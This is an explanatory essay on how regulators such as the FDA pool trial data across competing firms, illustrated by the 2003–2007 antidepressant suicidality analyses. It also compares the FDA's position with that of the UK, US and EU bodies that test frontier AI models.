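# Cross-firm information pooling by regulators in drug approval and AI model testing

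## The claim and the institutions behind it

Cross-firm information pooling means combining information from several firms' products to learn about risks they share, or about a new product of the same kind. Regulators are well placed to do this because competing firms that would never show each other their data may all have to show it to the same agency. The standard example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the trial results for every new medicine that companies want to sell in the United States. Since 2023, several governments have also set up bodies that deal with frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI models, and these bodies also see products from several competing developers.

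A hypothetical example illustrates the claim. Nine firms each develop a drug of the same type. Each firm gives its drug to 300 patients and a placebo (an inactive pill) to another 300, and finds six cases of a bad reaction among the patients on the drug and three among those on the placebo. No firm has much reason to worry, since a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time even if the drug had no effect. But the regulator has the data from all nine firms, and its reviewers count 54 cases against 27. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 200 tries. The firms made no mistakes and hid nothing, but only the regulator had enough data to find the problem. The FDA did something similar in 2004 with trials of antidepressants in children.

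### Liability or advance regulation

A government can let firms sell what they like and make them pay for the harm they cause (liability), or it can set requirements that firms must meet before they sell (advance regulation). In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) named four factors that should decide between them: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the full harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. The first factor usually favours liability, because a firm that knows its own product and expects to pay for accidents can work out for itself how careful to be.

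Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the argument into equations. A firm spends an amount x on care. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and does harm h. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. Under liability, however, victims sue with probability q and the firm can't pay more than its assets, y. The firm therefore minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), and takes too little care whenever q is below 1 or y is below h. But each firm knows its own h, so a firm with a more dangerous product still takes more care than a firm with a safer one, at least until the harm exceeds its assets. The regulator doesn't know any firm's h, so it has to set one standard for everyone. Its best option is to require the care that would suit a firm of average danger, which is too strict for safer firms and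 too lax for more dangerous ones.

The version of Shavell's model that bears on pooling changes one assumption by splitting harm into two components, h = h₁ + h₂. Each firm knows its own h₁, but only the regulator knows h₂, which is the same for all firms. If h₂ is much larger than the firms think, regulation works better than liability.

In his numerical example, the regulator's extra knowledge justifies adding a minimum standard of care to liability, but not replacing liability. The component that firms know lies anywhere between $0 and $90,000, and the common component is $0, $10,000 or $20,000 with equal probability. Firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit. They plan for the average common component, $10,000, and so take too little care when it is actually $20,000. In that case the regulator does best to require $81 of care from every firm and keep liability in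 place. The best requirement falls to $70 if the common component is $10,000, and there should be no requirement if it is $0. A standard without liability does worse than liability alone at all three values.

A regulator could know h₂ through expertise, which Shavell points to because judging health risks can take medical or epidemiological specialists. It could also learn h₂ by pooling information across firms. This advantage is probably more durable, because a firm can hire its own specialists, but hiring won't give it access to eight competitors' files.

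However, a regulator that has worked out h₂ can publish it. Once the firms believe the number, they are back in the basic model, where they know their own risks and the regulator has no advantage in knowledge. So pooling by itself supports only publishing the findings. It supports binding requirements only if firms also couldn't pay for the harm, victims wouldn't sue, or a law stops the regulator from publishing. Drugs plausibly meet the first two conditions. Shavell lists the mass use of drugs with harmful side effects among the risks that could cause extremely large losses, and notes that people often can't trace harm to their health back to its source.

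Regulators also learn from the public. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that safety regulation works better for widely sold products, such as drugs, cars and aircraft, partly because many people use them and report what goes wrong. Those reports come only after people have been harmed, whereas regulators can in principle pool data from trials run before a product's release. Polinsky and Shavell also acknowledge that regulators have limited knowledge and budgets, and that the firms they oversee may capture them.

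### Knowledge of one product and knowledge across products

Whether the regulator or the developer knows more therefore depends on the subject. The developer nearly always knows more about a single product. A drug company has the chemistry, the animal studies and the failed experiments. An AI developer has the training data, the earlier versions of the model and the records of how its own staff use it. This is Shavell's h₁, and no amount of pooling will let a regulator know it better than the developer does.

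A regulator may know more than any one company about what several products have in common. How much more depends on what rivals can find out about each other. A drug company can read its competitors' published trials and labels, but not their patient-level data (the trial records for each participant). An AI developer can buy access to a competitor's model on the day of its release and run any test it likes. A testing institute's advantage across products is therefore narrower than the FDA's. It comes mostly from access to models that are not yet on sale, versions without the safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests), and whatever developers disclose in confidence.

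An agency also has to look at the applications together. If it receives nine and judges each one alone, it knows no more about the shared risk than the nine firms did.

### How a drug gets approved in the United States

The FDA has its files because companies must submit one before they can sell a new drug. Congress imposed this requirement in two steps, each after a disaster, as the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) recounts. In 1938, after an elixir of the drug sulfanilamide had killed more than a hundred people, Congress required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a drug was safe before they marketed it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress also required proof that the drug worked.

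The sponsor is the firm that runs a drug's trials and applies for its approval. After laboratory and animal studies, the sponsor tests the drug in people, first in small trials mainly to assess safety and dose, then in larger ones to look for a benefit. The larger trials usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, often a placebo. Many patients get better, or feel ill, whatever they take, so the drug's effect shows only in the difference between the groups. The sponsor and FDA staff agree on the end points, which are the outcomes that will count as success. Some end points are surrogates, such as a shrinking tumour, which doctors can measure sooner than lasting remission.

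The sponsor then submits its application. FDA reviewers, including physicians and statisticians, check the sponsor's analyses and may redo them from the underlying data. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the FDA's drug center had about 3,000 employees and cost $760 million a year around 2010. The reviewers weigh benefits and risks together, since a drug with serious side effects may still be worth using to treat a deadly disease.

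An approved drug comes with a label, the official text on what the drug is for, how to use it and what can go wrong. The most serious risks go into a boxed warning, a short statement inside a black border at the top of the label. The drug stays on the market, and the warning is meant to change what doctors prescribe and watch for. Studies continue after approval, in phase 4.

The AI Now Institute credits the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski with the observation that people understood little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to find out. If she is right, the FDA's approval gate also leads firms to produce knowledge they would not otherwise have had, and a body without a gate would have less to pool.

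### The AI bodies

Three government bodies come closest to the FDA's position for frontier models. None of them requires a model to pass an approval process before release, and only the European one can compel a developer to do anything.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the government's science and technology department. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the institute had tested over 30 models and that the results had until then gone mainly to government and the AI companies. No UK statute requires developers to hand over models, so UK AISI tests only what developers agree to let it test, and it can't delay or stop a release.

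The American counterpart, a unit of the Commerce Department, started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, its tasks included voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its standing is uncertain. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials. A month later, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

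CAISSI works inside a voluntary system. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not require developers to get a license, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The administration finished the framework for this testing in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text had not been released. The US government can still block a model. The Congressional Research Service also reports that the administration required Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But that power belongs to the administration, and CAISSI's published tasks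 do not include anything similar.

Under a separate accord between the administration and six companies, each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This will pool information only if the companies choose the same auditor and let it compare them. Otherwise, they will be in the same position as the nine drug firms, each with only its own file.

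The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the 2024 AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model itself, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers date only from August 2026. The Office resembles the FDA in what it can demand, but a developer doesn't need its consent to release a model, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug.

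### What pooling needs

For the nine-file example to work, five things have to be true, and in practice each of them can fail.

- Coverage: the regulator needs data on most products of the kind. The FDA gets this from its gate. A voluntary scheme has a hole wherever a developer declines to take part, a weakness that the Congressional Research Service points out in the American one. The holes are unlikely to be random, either, since a developer that expects bad results has the most reason to stay away.
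- Comparable data: six cases and six cases add up to twelve only if both firms counted the same thing. Drug trials have end points tied to a particular disease. A general-purpose model has no such anchor, and the AI Now Institute doubts that anyone can judge its safety and efficacy in the FDA's manner while the full range of its uses is unknown. On the other hand, an institute that runs one test on every model gets more uniform results than an agency that has to reconcile trials designed by nine different firms.
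- Similar products: suppose that only one of the nine drugs is at fault, with twelve cases against three in its own trials and three against three everywhere else. The total is 36 against 27, which could easily be chance, and a reviewer who looks only at the total will miss a problem that was visible in one file.
- Permission to use the data: firms hand over their files to get their own products through, and much of the content is a trade secret. Whether an agency may use one firm's file against another firm's product is a question of law, and the answer may depend on whether it wants to issue a warning, demand a new test or decide on an approval.
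- Power to act: the FDA can refuse a drug, though the AI Now Institute finds that its grip weakens considerably once a product is on sale. UK AISI and CAISSI can report a weakness they have seen in several models to the developers and to their own governments. Whether anything then changes is up to someone else.

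## How the FDA found a suicide-related risk across nine antidepressants

Around 2000, American doctors were prescribing antidepressants to a fast-growing number of children and teenagers. Many of the drugs were SSRIs (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors), a newer type that includes Prozac, Paxil and Zoloft. By 2003 the FDA had approved only fluoxetine (Prozac) for depression in children, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug "off-label", for a use or age group that the FDA has not approved. In 1991, a committee of outside advisers to the FDA had found no clear evidence that fluoxetine raised the risk of suicide (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009, *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*).

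### One company's file

The case began on 22 May 2003, when GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sent the FDA an analysis of its own trials of paroxetine (Paxil) in children and teenagers, according to the FDA epidemiologist Andrew Mosholder (2004) in *Suicidality in pediatric clinical trials with paroxetine and other antidepressant drugs*. GSK had searched its records by computer for side effects that might have been suicidal. Reviewers who didn't know which patients had taken the drug then decided which events counted. They found suicide-related events in 3.4% of patients on paroxetine and 0.9% of those on placebo, according to Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) in *Duty to Warn*. The difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce it.

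This was a signal, meaning evidence that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to investigate but not yet proof. The harm was suicidality, which in these trials means suicidal thinking or behaviour, not death by suicide. None of the children and teenagers in the trials the FDA later analysed died by suicide.

British regulators, acting on paroxetine alone, warned against using it for depression in under-18s. Spielmans and colleagues write that the FDA gave similar advice within days, until it could examine more data.

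Nobody yet knew whether the problem lay with paroxetine or with antidepressants in general. On 22 July 2003 the FDA sent identical letters to the makers of eight other drugs, asking them to repeat GSK's analysis. Each company had to search its records for text fragments such as "suic", "overdos" and "cut", and discard false matches such as "acute", which contains "cut". It also had to read the accounts of all serious side effects for anything the search had missed. All the companies replied within a few months.

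In the meantime, Mosholder went by hand through the reports that the FDA already held on seven of the other drugs. By early September, he had found a significant excess of suicidal events overall. The agency therefore had much of the evidence in its files before anyone sent a letter, but apparently nobody combined it until one company gave a warning.

### Mosholder's count

The companies' replies, together with the paroxetine data, covered 22 trials and 4,250 patients. In the table, "events" is the number of patients with at least one suicide-related event. The rate ratio is the rate of events per year of treatment on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. The 95% interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well, and a result is statistically significant if that range does not include 1.

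| Drug | Trials | Events on drug | Events on placebo | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine | 5 | 25 of 642 | 7 of 549 | 2.69 (1.20–6.00) |
| Venlafaxine | 4 | 13 of 339 | 4 of 342 | 3.33 (1.08–10.33) |
| Sertraline | 2 | 6 of 281 | 3 of 279 | 2.03 (0.51–8.16) |
| Citalopram | 2 | 17 of 210 | 11 of 197 | 1.41 (0.66–3.00) |
| Fluoxetine | 4 | 9 of 249 | 8 of 209 | 0.88 (0.34–2.30) |
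| Mirtazapine | 1 | 1 of 170 | 1 of 88 | 0.53 (0.007–41.45) |
| Nefazodone | 2 | 2 of 279 | 0 of 189 | no ratio possible |
| Fluvoxamine | 1 | 1 of 57 | 0 of 63 | no ratio possible |
| Bupropion | 1 | 0 of 71 | 0 of 36 | no ratio possible |
| All | 22 | 74 of 2,298 | 34 of 1,952 | 1.86 (1.25–2.78) |

The bottom row is a pooled analysis, a statistical analysis that combines the data of several studies. Mosholder didn't get 1.86 by dividing one total by the other. Placebo patients in one citalopram trial had events at a rate of 0.42 a year, while several other trials had none on placebo at all, so a simple total could mistake differences between trials for an effect of the drugs. He used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which compares patients only with others in the same trial. Suppose trial i had aᵢ events in Tᵢ years of treatment on the drug and bᵢ events in Sᵢ years on placebo. The combined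 ratio is then

Σ aᵢSᵢ/(Tᵢ + Sᵢ) ÷ Σ bᵢTᵢ/(Tᵢ + Sᵢ).

Bupropion dropped out of this calculation because its trial had no events and its maker had not supplied the treatment times.

In the depression trials, the excess was about one serious event for every 12 patient-years of treatment (48 patients treated for three months each, for example). Mosholder read the overall result as evidence of a class effect, a harm shared by drugs of the same kind, but added that the data couldn't show how far it applied to any particular drug.

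The companies followed the letter in different ways. Forest, which made citalopram, read the serious events without hiding who had taken the drug, and found six more patients in an extra search by hand. Lilly, which made fluoxetine, had not systematically recorded what happened to patients after they finished a trial. GSK and Wyeth, the maker of venlafaxine, started the 30-day follow-up at different points.

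It was also unclear what should count as an event. The 108 patients included a girl who had slapped herself in the face and another who had kicked a cabinet in anger. Forest had classed six patients as having attempted suicide only because the term "suicide attempt" appeared in the database, with no description of self-injury.

The FDA had arranged for specialists at Columbia University to reclassify the cases, but Mosholder didn't think doctors and families should have to wait for the results. He argued that random mistakes in classifying events affect the drug and placebo groups alike, so they make a real difference harder to detect but seldom create a false one. A false signal of this size would require the companies to have missed events mainly among placebo patients, and he couldn't think of a reason why they would have. He expected the reclassification to change the results for individual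 trials and drugs more than the overall finding.

He therefore proposed immediately discouraging off-label use in children, especially the use of drugs other than fluoxetine for depression. Fluoxetine had the most favourable risk estimate of the better-studied drugs and was the only one with convincing evidence that it helped depressed children. Reviewers had judged only three of 15 depression trials in children positive, and two of those three tested fluoxetine. He also warned against stopping treatment suddenly or without medical supervision.

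Mosholder was due to present his findings to an FDA advisory committee on 2 February 2004, but the agency cancelled his presentation. His memo is dated 18 February, although it refers to the meeting as upcoming.

### The reclassification and the second analysis

The Columbia specialists read descriptions of the events without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and classified them all by the same standard. They separated suicide attempts, preparations for an attempt and suicidal thoughts from self-injury with unclear intent and from cases with too little information to classify. FDA staff also obtained patient-level data for the trials, so they no longer depended on each company's own tables.

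Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin published the resulting analysis in 2006 as *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs*. It covered nine drugs and 4,582 patients in 24 trials. Companies ran 23 of the trials, and the US National Institute of Mental Health funded the other, the Treatment for Adolescents With Depression Study (TADS). Sixteen trials tested the drugs for depression, and the rest for conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Four trials had no events, so they did not contribute to the risk ratio, which here compares the share of patients with an event in each group.

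Patients on the drugs were 1.95 times as likely as those on placebo to show suicidal thinking or behaviour, with an interval from 1.28 to 2.98. For SSRIs in depression trials alone, the ratio was 1.66 (1.02 to 2.68). In absolute terms, the drugs were associated with about two additional cases for every 100 patients treated. TADS was the only trial with a significant result of its own. (Other accounts give different numbers. Spielmans and colleagues, for instance, report 23 trials and an odds ratio of 1.71.)

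Mosholder's prediction had proved largely correct. The overall ratio hardly changed, although two company trials, one of paroxetine and one of venlafaxine, were no longer statistically significant on their own, as they had been in his count.

The months of reclassification may have been worthwhile, because the FDA couldn't have known the answer in advance, and a warning based on a count that included a slap in the face and a kicked cabinet would have been easy to attack. But Mosholder wanted interim advice while the reclassification went on, and had not asked the agency to skip it. The case for interim advice looks strong, given that most of these drugs had not been shown to help the children who were taking them.

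Two FDA advisory committees reviewed the new analysis together in 2004 and recommended a boxed warning. Their vote was not unanimous, according to *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients* (2019). The FDA announced the warning in October 2004 and applied it to antidepressants as a class, including fluoxetine. The new labels came into use in early 2005, about 20 months after GSK submitted its file.

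### The adult trials

The committees also asked the FDA to look for the same effect in adults, which was a much larger job. Stone and colleagues report that eight companies sent in data on every participant in their placebo-controlled adult trials between September 2005 and September 2006. After exclusions, the analysis covered 372 trials and 99,231 people. Because there were so many participants, the companies arranged the classification of events themselves, using the Columbia scheme and raters who didn't know which treatment each person had received.

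The team found no increase in suicidality among adults as a whole. The odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.02. (An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio when events are this rare.) But the odds ratio changed steeply with age among the 77,207 participants in trials for psychiatric conditions.

| Age | Suicidal thinking or behaviour | Suicidal behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) | 2.30 (1.04–5.09) |
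| 25–64 | 0.79 (0.64–0.98) | 0.87 (0.58–1.29) |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18–0.76) | 0.06 (0.01–0.58) |

The odds ratio for suicidality fell by about 2.6% with each year of age. The overall figure therefore depends mostly on the ages of the people the companies recruited, and Stone and colleagues warn against applying it to other populations.

The age pattern also helps answer a doubt about the trials in children. Patients on a drug might only seem more suicidal, because treatment makes them more willing to talk or because side effects bring them to a doctor who then asks. Mosholder had been unable to think of a one-sided error like this. However, it doesn't readily explain why the effect fades and then reverses with age, or why it is larger for behaviour than for thoughts.

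The whole dataset contained only eight suicides, far too few to show whether the drugs affect deaths. The trials were also short, and companies rarely enrol the patients at highest risk in a trial where they might get a placebo. In May 2007 the FDA extended the boxed warning to people aged 18 to 24 (Thiagayson, 2025, *The Black Box warning*). The revised label also included a description of the age pattern and a statement that depression itself raises the risk of suicide.

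### How much of this needed pooling?

GSK found the original problem in its own data, without pooling, and regulators in two countries had restricted paroxetine before the FDA asked any other company for data. Venlafaxine's results were also significant on their own.

Pooling added a reason to worry about the other drugs, and Mosholder's appendix lets readers check how strong that reason was. Applying his method to the same trials without paroxetine gives a rate ratio of about 1.6, with an interval from just above 1 to 2.6, so the pattern did not depend on GSK's drug. Excluding venlafaxine as well gives a ratio of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.3. The data for the remaining drugs therefore leaned towards harm but were also compatible with no effect.

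A warning on all antidepressants therefore rested partly on the assumption that drugs that work in similar ways share their risks. The assumption was reasonable, since single trials were too small to show whether any one drug raised the risk, but the counts alone didn't prove it.

Fluoxetine shows why the assumption was worth making. In Mosholder's table it looked like the safe exception, with a ratio of 0.88. Spielmans and colleagues give the published counts from TADS, a later trial of fluoxetine, in which 10 of 109 teenagers on fluoxetine alone had suicidal events, compared with 3 of 112 on placebo. The FDA's slightly different count gave a risk ratio of 4.62, with a very wide interval of 1.02 to 20.92. Adding the published TADS counts to Mosholder's would raise fluoxetine's ratio from slightly below 1 to roughly 1.5. A regulator that had exempted fluoxetine because of the drug's own results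 would soon have had to reconsider.

No company ran TADS, so it fits poorly with the view that the discovery came from company files. The overall finding didn't depend on TADS, since Mosholder had reached almost the same ratio without it, but the case against an exemption for fluoxetine did.

The files also had gaps that pooling could not fill. The best-documented example is the paroxetine trial known as Study 329. Spielmans and colleagues trace how the number of suicidal events in its paroxetine group varied by source. The journal article reported five, mostly under the label "emotional lability", the FDA's analysis had eight, and independent researchers who got access to the original case forms years later counted ten. The FDA did much better than a reader of the journals could have, but it still relied on companies to find and hand over the right cases. Nobody knows whether other trials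 had similar omissions.

For the adult trials, the FDA could check the companies' work more thoroughly. The law requires companies to submit nearly all trials on people in the United States for review in advance, so the FDA has a record of virtually every one. Stone and colleagues compared the companies' lists with those records. Most of the 372 trials were unpublished, and the published ones rarely mentioned suicidality.

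Even so, two earlier teams without access to the original patient data had already analysed SSRI trials in adults, and their overall results nearly matched the FDA's. For non-fatal self-harm, for example, one team's odds ratio was 1.29 and the FDA's was 1.25. But the teams had missed the age pattern. In this instance, the patient-level data mattered less for estimating the average than for showing which age groups it didn't fit.

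### Did the warning do harm?

The trials compare a drug with a placebo, so they can't show the effects of putting a frightening government warning on the drug's label. The warning may prevent harm if it leads doctors to monitor young patients more closely, but even an accurate warning may cause deaths if it leads doctors to stop treating depression.

Critics have argued since 2007 that the warning caused deaths. That year, Gibbons and colleagues reported that youth suicides in the United States rose 14% between 2003 and 2004, as antidepressant prescriptions for children began to fall. They also reported that youth suicides in the Netherlands rose 49% from 2003 to 2005, while prescriptions fell 22%.

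Spielmans and colleagues, who defend the warning, reply that it came out only in October 2004 and can hardly explain a rise over the whole of that year. The FDA had been issuing public advisories since 2003, however, which weakens this objection. Their other objections are stronger. Gibbons and colleagues did not test the American trend statistically, and they predicted a further rise in suicides among under-15s in 2005 that did not occur. In the Netherlands, suicides rose from 34 to 51, then fell slightly the following year while prescriptions kept falling.

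A second influential study, by Lu and colleagues in 2014, reported more suicide attempts among young Americans after the warnings. It had no direct data on attempts and counted poisonings with psychiatric drugs instead. Barber and colleagues objected that this measure misses 60% of attempts and that a third of the poisonings are not attempts. Two of them had worked on the study that Lu's team cited to support the measure. Barber's team also listed five other data sources that showed no increase in attempts or deaths. Prescriptions to the young people in Lu's sample had also barely fallen, by less than one percentage point.

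Britain is a better test because prescribing fell much further there. Wheeler and colleagues found that antidepressant prescriptions for young people dropped by 40 to 50% between 2003 and 2005. Suicides among 12- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales had been declining since 1993, and that trend didn't change. The trend in hospital admissions for self-harm in England didn't change either. If a smaller fall in prescriptions had caused a wave of suicides in America, the larger fall in Britain should have had a visible effect on these figures.

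But all of these studies compare national trends, which can wrongly suggest that antidepressants prevent or cause suicides. A Swedish analysis first found that higher antidepressant sales went with fewer suicides. After adjustment for factors such as unemployment and alcohol sales, that link disappeared, and among people up to 25 higher sales went with more suicides, though this doesn't show that the drugs caused them.

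Other critics have disputed the trial finding itself. Gibbons and colleagues later reanalysed trials of fluoxetine and reported no added risk of suicidality in young people, but they measured suicidality with a question from a depression questionnaire. In GSK's paroxetine trials, questions of that kind had shown no difference between drug and placebo, while reports of actual events showed a nearly fourfold difference. The reanalysis therefore does little to undermine the FDA's result.

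The dispute has continued. Stephen Soumerai of Harvard and his colleagues reviewed the research on the warnings in 2024 and concluded that they had done harm with no visible benefit. They urged the FDA to remove the boxed warning or move it to the list of routine warnings, as reported in HealthDay's *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?* (2024). Soumerai argues that the harms are too consistent across studies to be a coincidence. But consistency is weaker evidence if the studies share a weakness, and before-and-after comparisons all struggle to separate the warning's effects from those of other changes at the time. Goodman and Storch (2020), in a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, praise the defence of the warning but stress that the evidence about its consequences is mostly correlational. Goodman had chaired the FDA committee proceedings that led to the warning.

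The finding that antidepressants raise suicidality in young people during short trials is fairly secure. It is not well established that the warning has led to deaths or that it has prevented any. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, conclude that the drugs protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicide in younger people. This is compatible with the FDA's finding, since suicidal thoughts and non-fatal behaviour are far more common than deaths.

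There is no public sign that the FDA is reconsidering the warning for young people, and recent political pressure has mostly been for more warnings. The Associated Press' *Top FDA drug official is trying to hire a friend* (2026) reports that the FDA's top drug regulator prioritized reviewing a petition for a boxed warning about SSRIs in pregnancy. Outside experts told the news agency that the petition relied on flimsy data. The FDA does sometimes withdraw suicide warnings. HealthDay's *FDA Moves to Remove Suicide Warnings From GLP-1 Weight Loss Drugs* (2026) reports that in January 2026 it asked the makers of those drugs to drop their warnings after a review of 91 trials.

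Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), also moved towards more prominent warnings in October 2026, when it announced that antidepressant leaflets would carry a new boxed warning pointing patients to the information on suicidal thoughts. Its chief safety officer said the aim was to make existing warnings clearer, not to discourage use. The American dispute has been about whether a regulator can make warnings clearer without discouraging use.

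## When combined files tell more than any single firm's file

In the example of the nine firms, no company had enough patients to find the problem alone. A standard formula shows how many it would have taken. Suppose 2% of people have a bad reaction while taking a placebo, and a drug doubles that to 4%. The number of patients a trial needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

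where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The figure 1.96 holds the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The figure 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With risks of 4% and 2%, n is about 1,140, so the whole trial needs about 2,280 patients.

The trials in the FDA's analysis of antidepressants in children had about 190 patients each on average. If a drug doubled the risk from 2% to 4%, a trial that size would average about four cases on the drug and two on placebo. An exact test, which suits such small counts, would find a significant difference in fewer than one trial in 20. In more than a quarter of such trials, the placebo group would have at least as many cases as the drug group, which might well reassure the sponsor.

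A sponsor can combine its own trials, so the fair comparison is between a firm's whole file and the regulator's. GSK's five paroxetine trials had 1,191 patients, about half the number needed to reliably detect a doubling from 2% to 4%. GSK found a problem anyway because the difference in its data was nearly fourfold. The FDA's 24 trials had 4,582 patients, enough for about a 98% chance of detecting a doubling.

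But even pooled files can have too few patients to detect a rare harm. If both risks were 20 times smaller (0.1% and 0.2%), a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group. Nine firms with 600 patients each would have only 5,400 between them. For harms that rare, the evidence has to come mostly from people who take the drug after approval.

### Using old files to judge a new product

The calculation so far assumes that all the patients took the same drug. Regulators often face a harder question, such as how much the files on nine earlier products should affect reviewers' view of a tenth.

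A standard statistical model gives an answer. It uses the logarithm of the risk ratio, because on that scale a doubled risk and a halved risk are equally far from no effect. Suppose the true log risk ratios of similar products vary around a typical value with standard deviation t. Each firm's trials estimate the value for its own product with standard error s, the usual size of the error due to chance. The regulator averages the estimates for k products. Each estimate can miss the typical value because the product is unusual or because its trials were unlucky, so the average has variance (t² + s²)/k. The new product will also differ from the typical one, which adds another t². The variance of the regulator's prediction for the new product is therefore

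t² + (t² + s²)/k.

Adding more files shrinks the term on the right towards zero but leaves the standalone t² unchanged. Even with unlimited files, a regulator would know the typical product exactly but not how far the new one departs from it.

The new product also has its own trials. The best combined estimate weights the prediction and the product's own result by the inverse of their variances. Its variance is 1 ÷ (1/V + 1/s²), where V is the variance of the prediction and s is the standard error of the product's own result. The table shows the standard error of the combined estimate when s = 0.5. A firm gets an s of about 0.5 from 300 patients in each group if 12 have a bad reaction on the drug and six on placebo.

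| Variation between products | New product's file alone | With 3 other files | With 9 other files | With unlimited files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (t = 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Large (t = 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Suppose the best estimate is that the new drug doubles the risk. Using only the drug's own file, the reviewers get a 95% interval for the risk ratio of about 0.75 to 5.3, so the drug could be harmless. If they add nine other files and variation between products is small, the interval narrows to between 1.4 and 2.9, and they can be fairly confident that there is a problem. With large variation, the interval is 0.9 to 4.4, and no number of extra files would rule out a harmless drug.

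The new product's own trials should contribute about 13% of the combined estimate when products vary little and about 63% when they vary a lot.

So the value of a large archive depends much more on how alike the products are than on how many files it holds. But the regulator has to estimate t from the same noisy files. For example, the spread among the six antidepressants with usable ratios in Mosholder's table is compatible with both t = 0.1 and t = 0.6, so the FDA could not have told from those counts alone which value was closer to the truth.

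The model makes other assumptions that may fail. It treats the new product as a random draw from the same family as the old ones, which would be wrong if a firm had redesigned its drug to avoid a known side effect. It also assumes that the log ratios follow a bell curve and that every file is equally precise, though an analyst can easily relax both assumptions. The most dangerous assumption is that the firms' errors are independent. If every firm uses the same questionnaire and it misses the same cases, all nine estimates are wrong in the same direction, and averaging them makes the result more precise without removing the shared error.

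The sample-size argument is weaker for AI models, because a testing institute can run the same task on a model thousands of times, whereas patients are scarce and expensive. The institute can therefore make s very small without data from other developers' models. If s were 0.05 and t were 0.6, the new model's own results should get more than 99% of the weight. However, repetition reduces only chance error. Testers still wouldn't know whether their prompts and tools brought out the model's full ability, or whether a high score means real-world harm. Experience with other developers' models could help answer those questions if the models are similar enough for the lessons to apply.

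### What else a regulator learns from many files

A firm that reads about its rivals' trials in journals sees a biased selection. Kapczynski (2018), in *Dangerous Times*, reports a 2008 study by Turner and colleagues that compared journal articles with FDA reviews of 74 antidepressant trials. The FDA considered 38 of the trials (51%) positive. Journals published 51 of the 74 and presented 48 of those (94%) as positive.

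Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 24 that the FDA considered clearly negative, 16 were never published, five were published as positive, and only three as negative.

A company planning a new antidepressant could read every published article and conclude that trials of such drugs nearly always succeed, while FDA reviewers knew that about half did not. Reading more articles would not have corrected this error, because more data reduces chance error but not selection bias. Turner's team studied whether the drugs worked, but reports of harm could be subject to the same bias, since a firm has at least as much reason to withhold them.

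Journals sometimes publish only part of a trial's results. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, researchers who published a study of the painkiller Celebrex already had a full 12 months of data but didn't disclose them. The 12-month results showed no advantage over other drugs. The FDA had those results and never let the company claim that Celebrex reduced ulcers. But the article still helped create a huge market for the drug, so the FDA's better information did limited good while doctors were relying on the article.

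*Innovation or Stagnation* (2004), the FDA's report on the slowdown in new medicines, argued that the agency's files gave it "the only broad, cross-cutting knowledge about how certain investigational products fail". The FDA reasoned that industry scientists see problems only in their own products and that firms can't share the details of most failed programmes.

Two surrogate end points were available as a common measure for HIV drugs: the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and the amount of virus in the blood. A surrogate is useful only if changes in it go with changes in health, and one firm's trials of one drug are a weak basis for judging that. The FDA brought together the organisations that held the data, analysed the data with industry and academic scientists, and advised companies on how to design trials around the new measures. Some drugs then reached the market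 three and a half years after their first use in people. The agency also analysed blood pressure trials that used automatic monitors and concluded that such trials did not need a placebo group.

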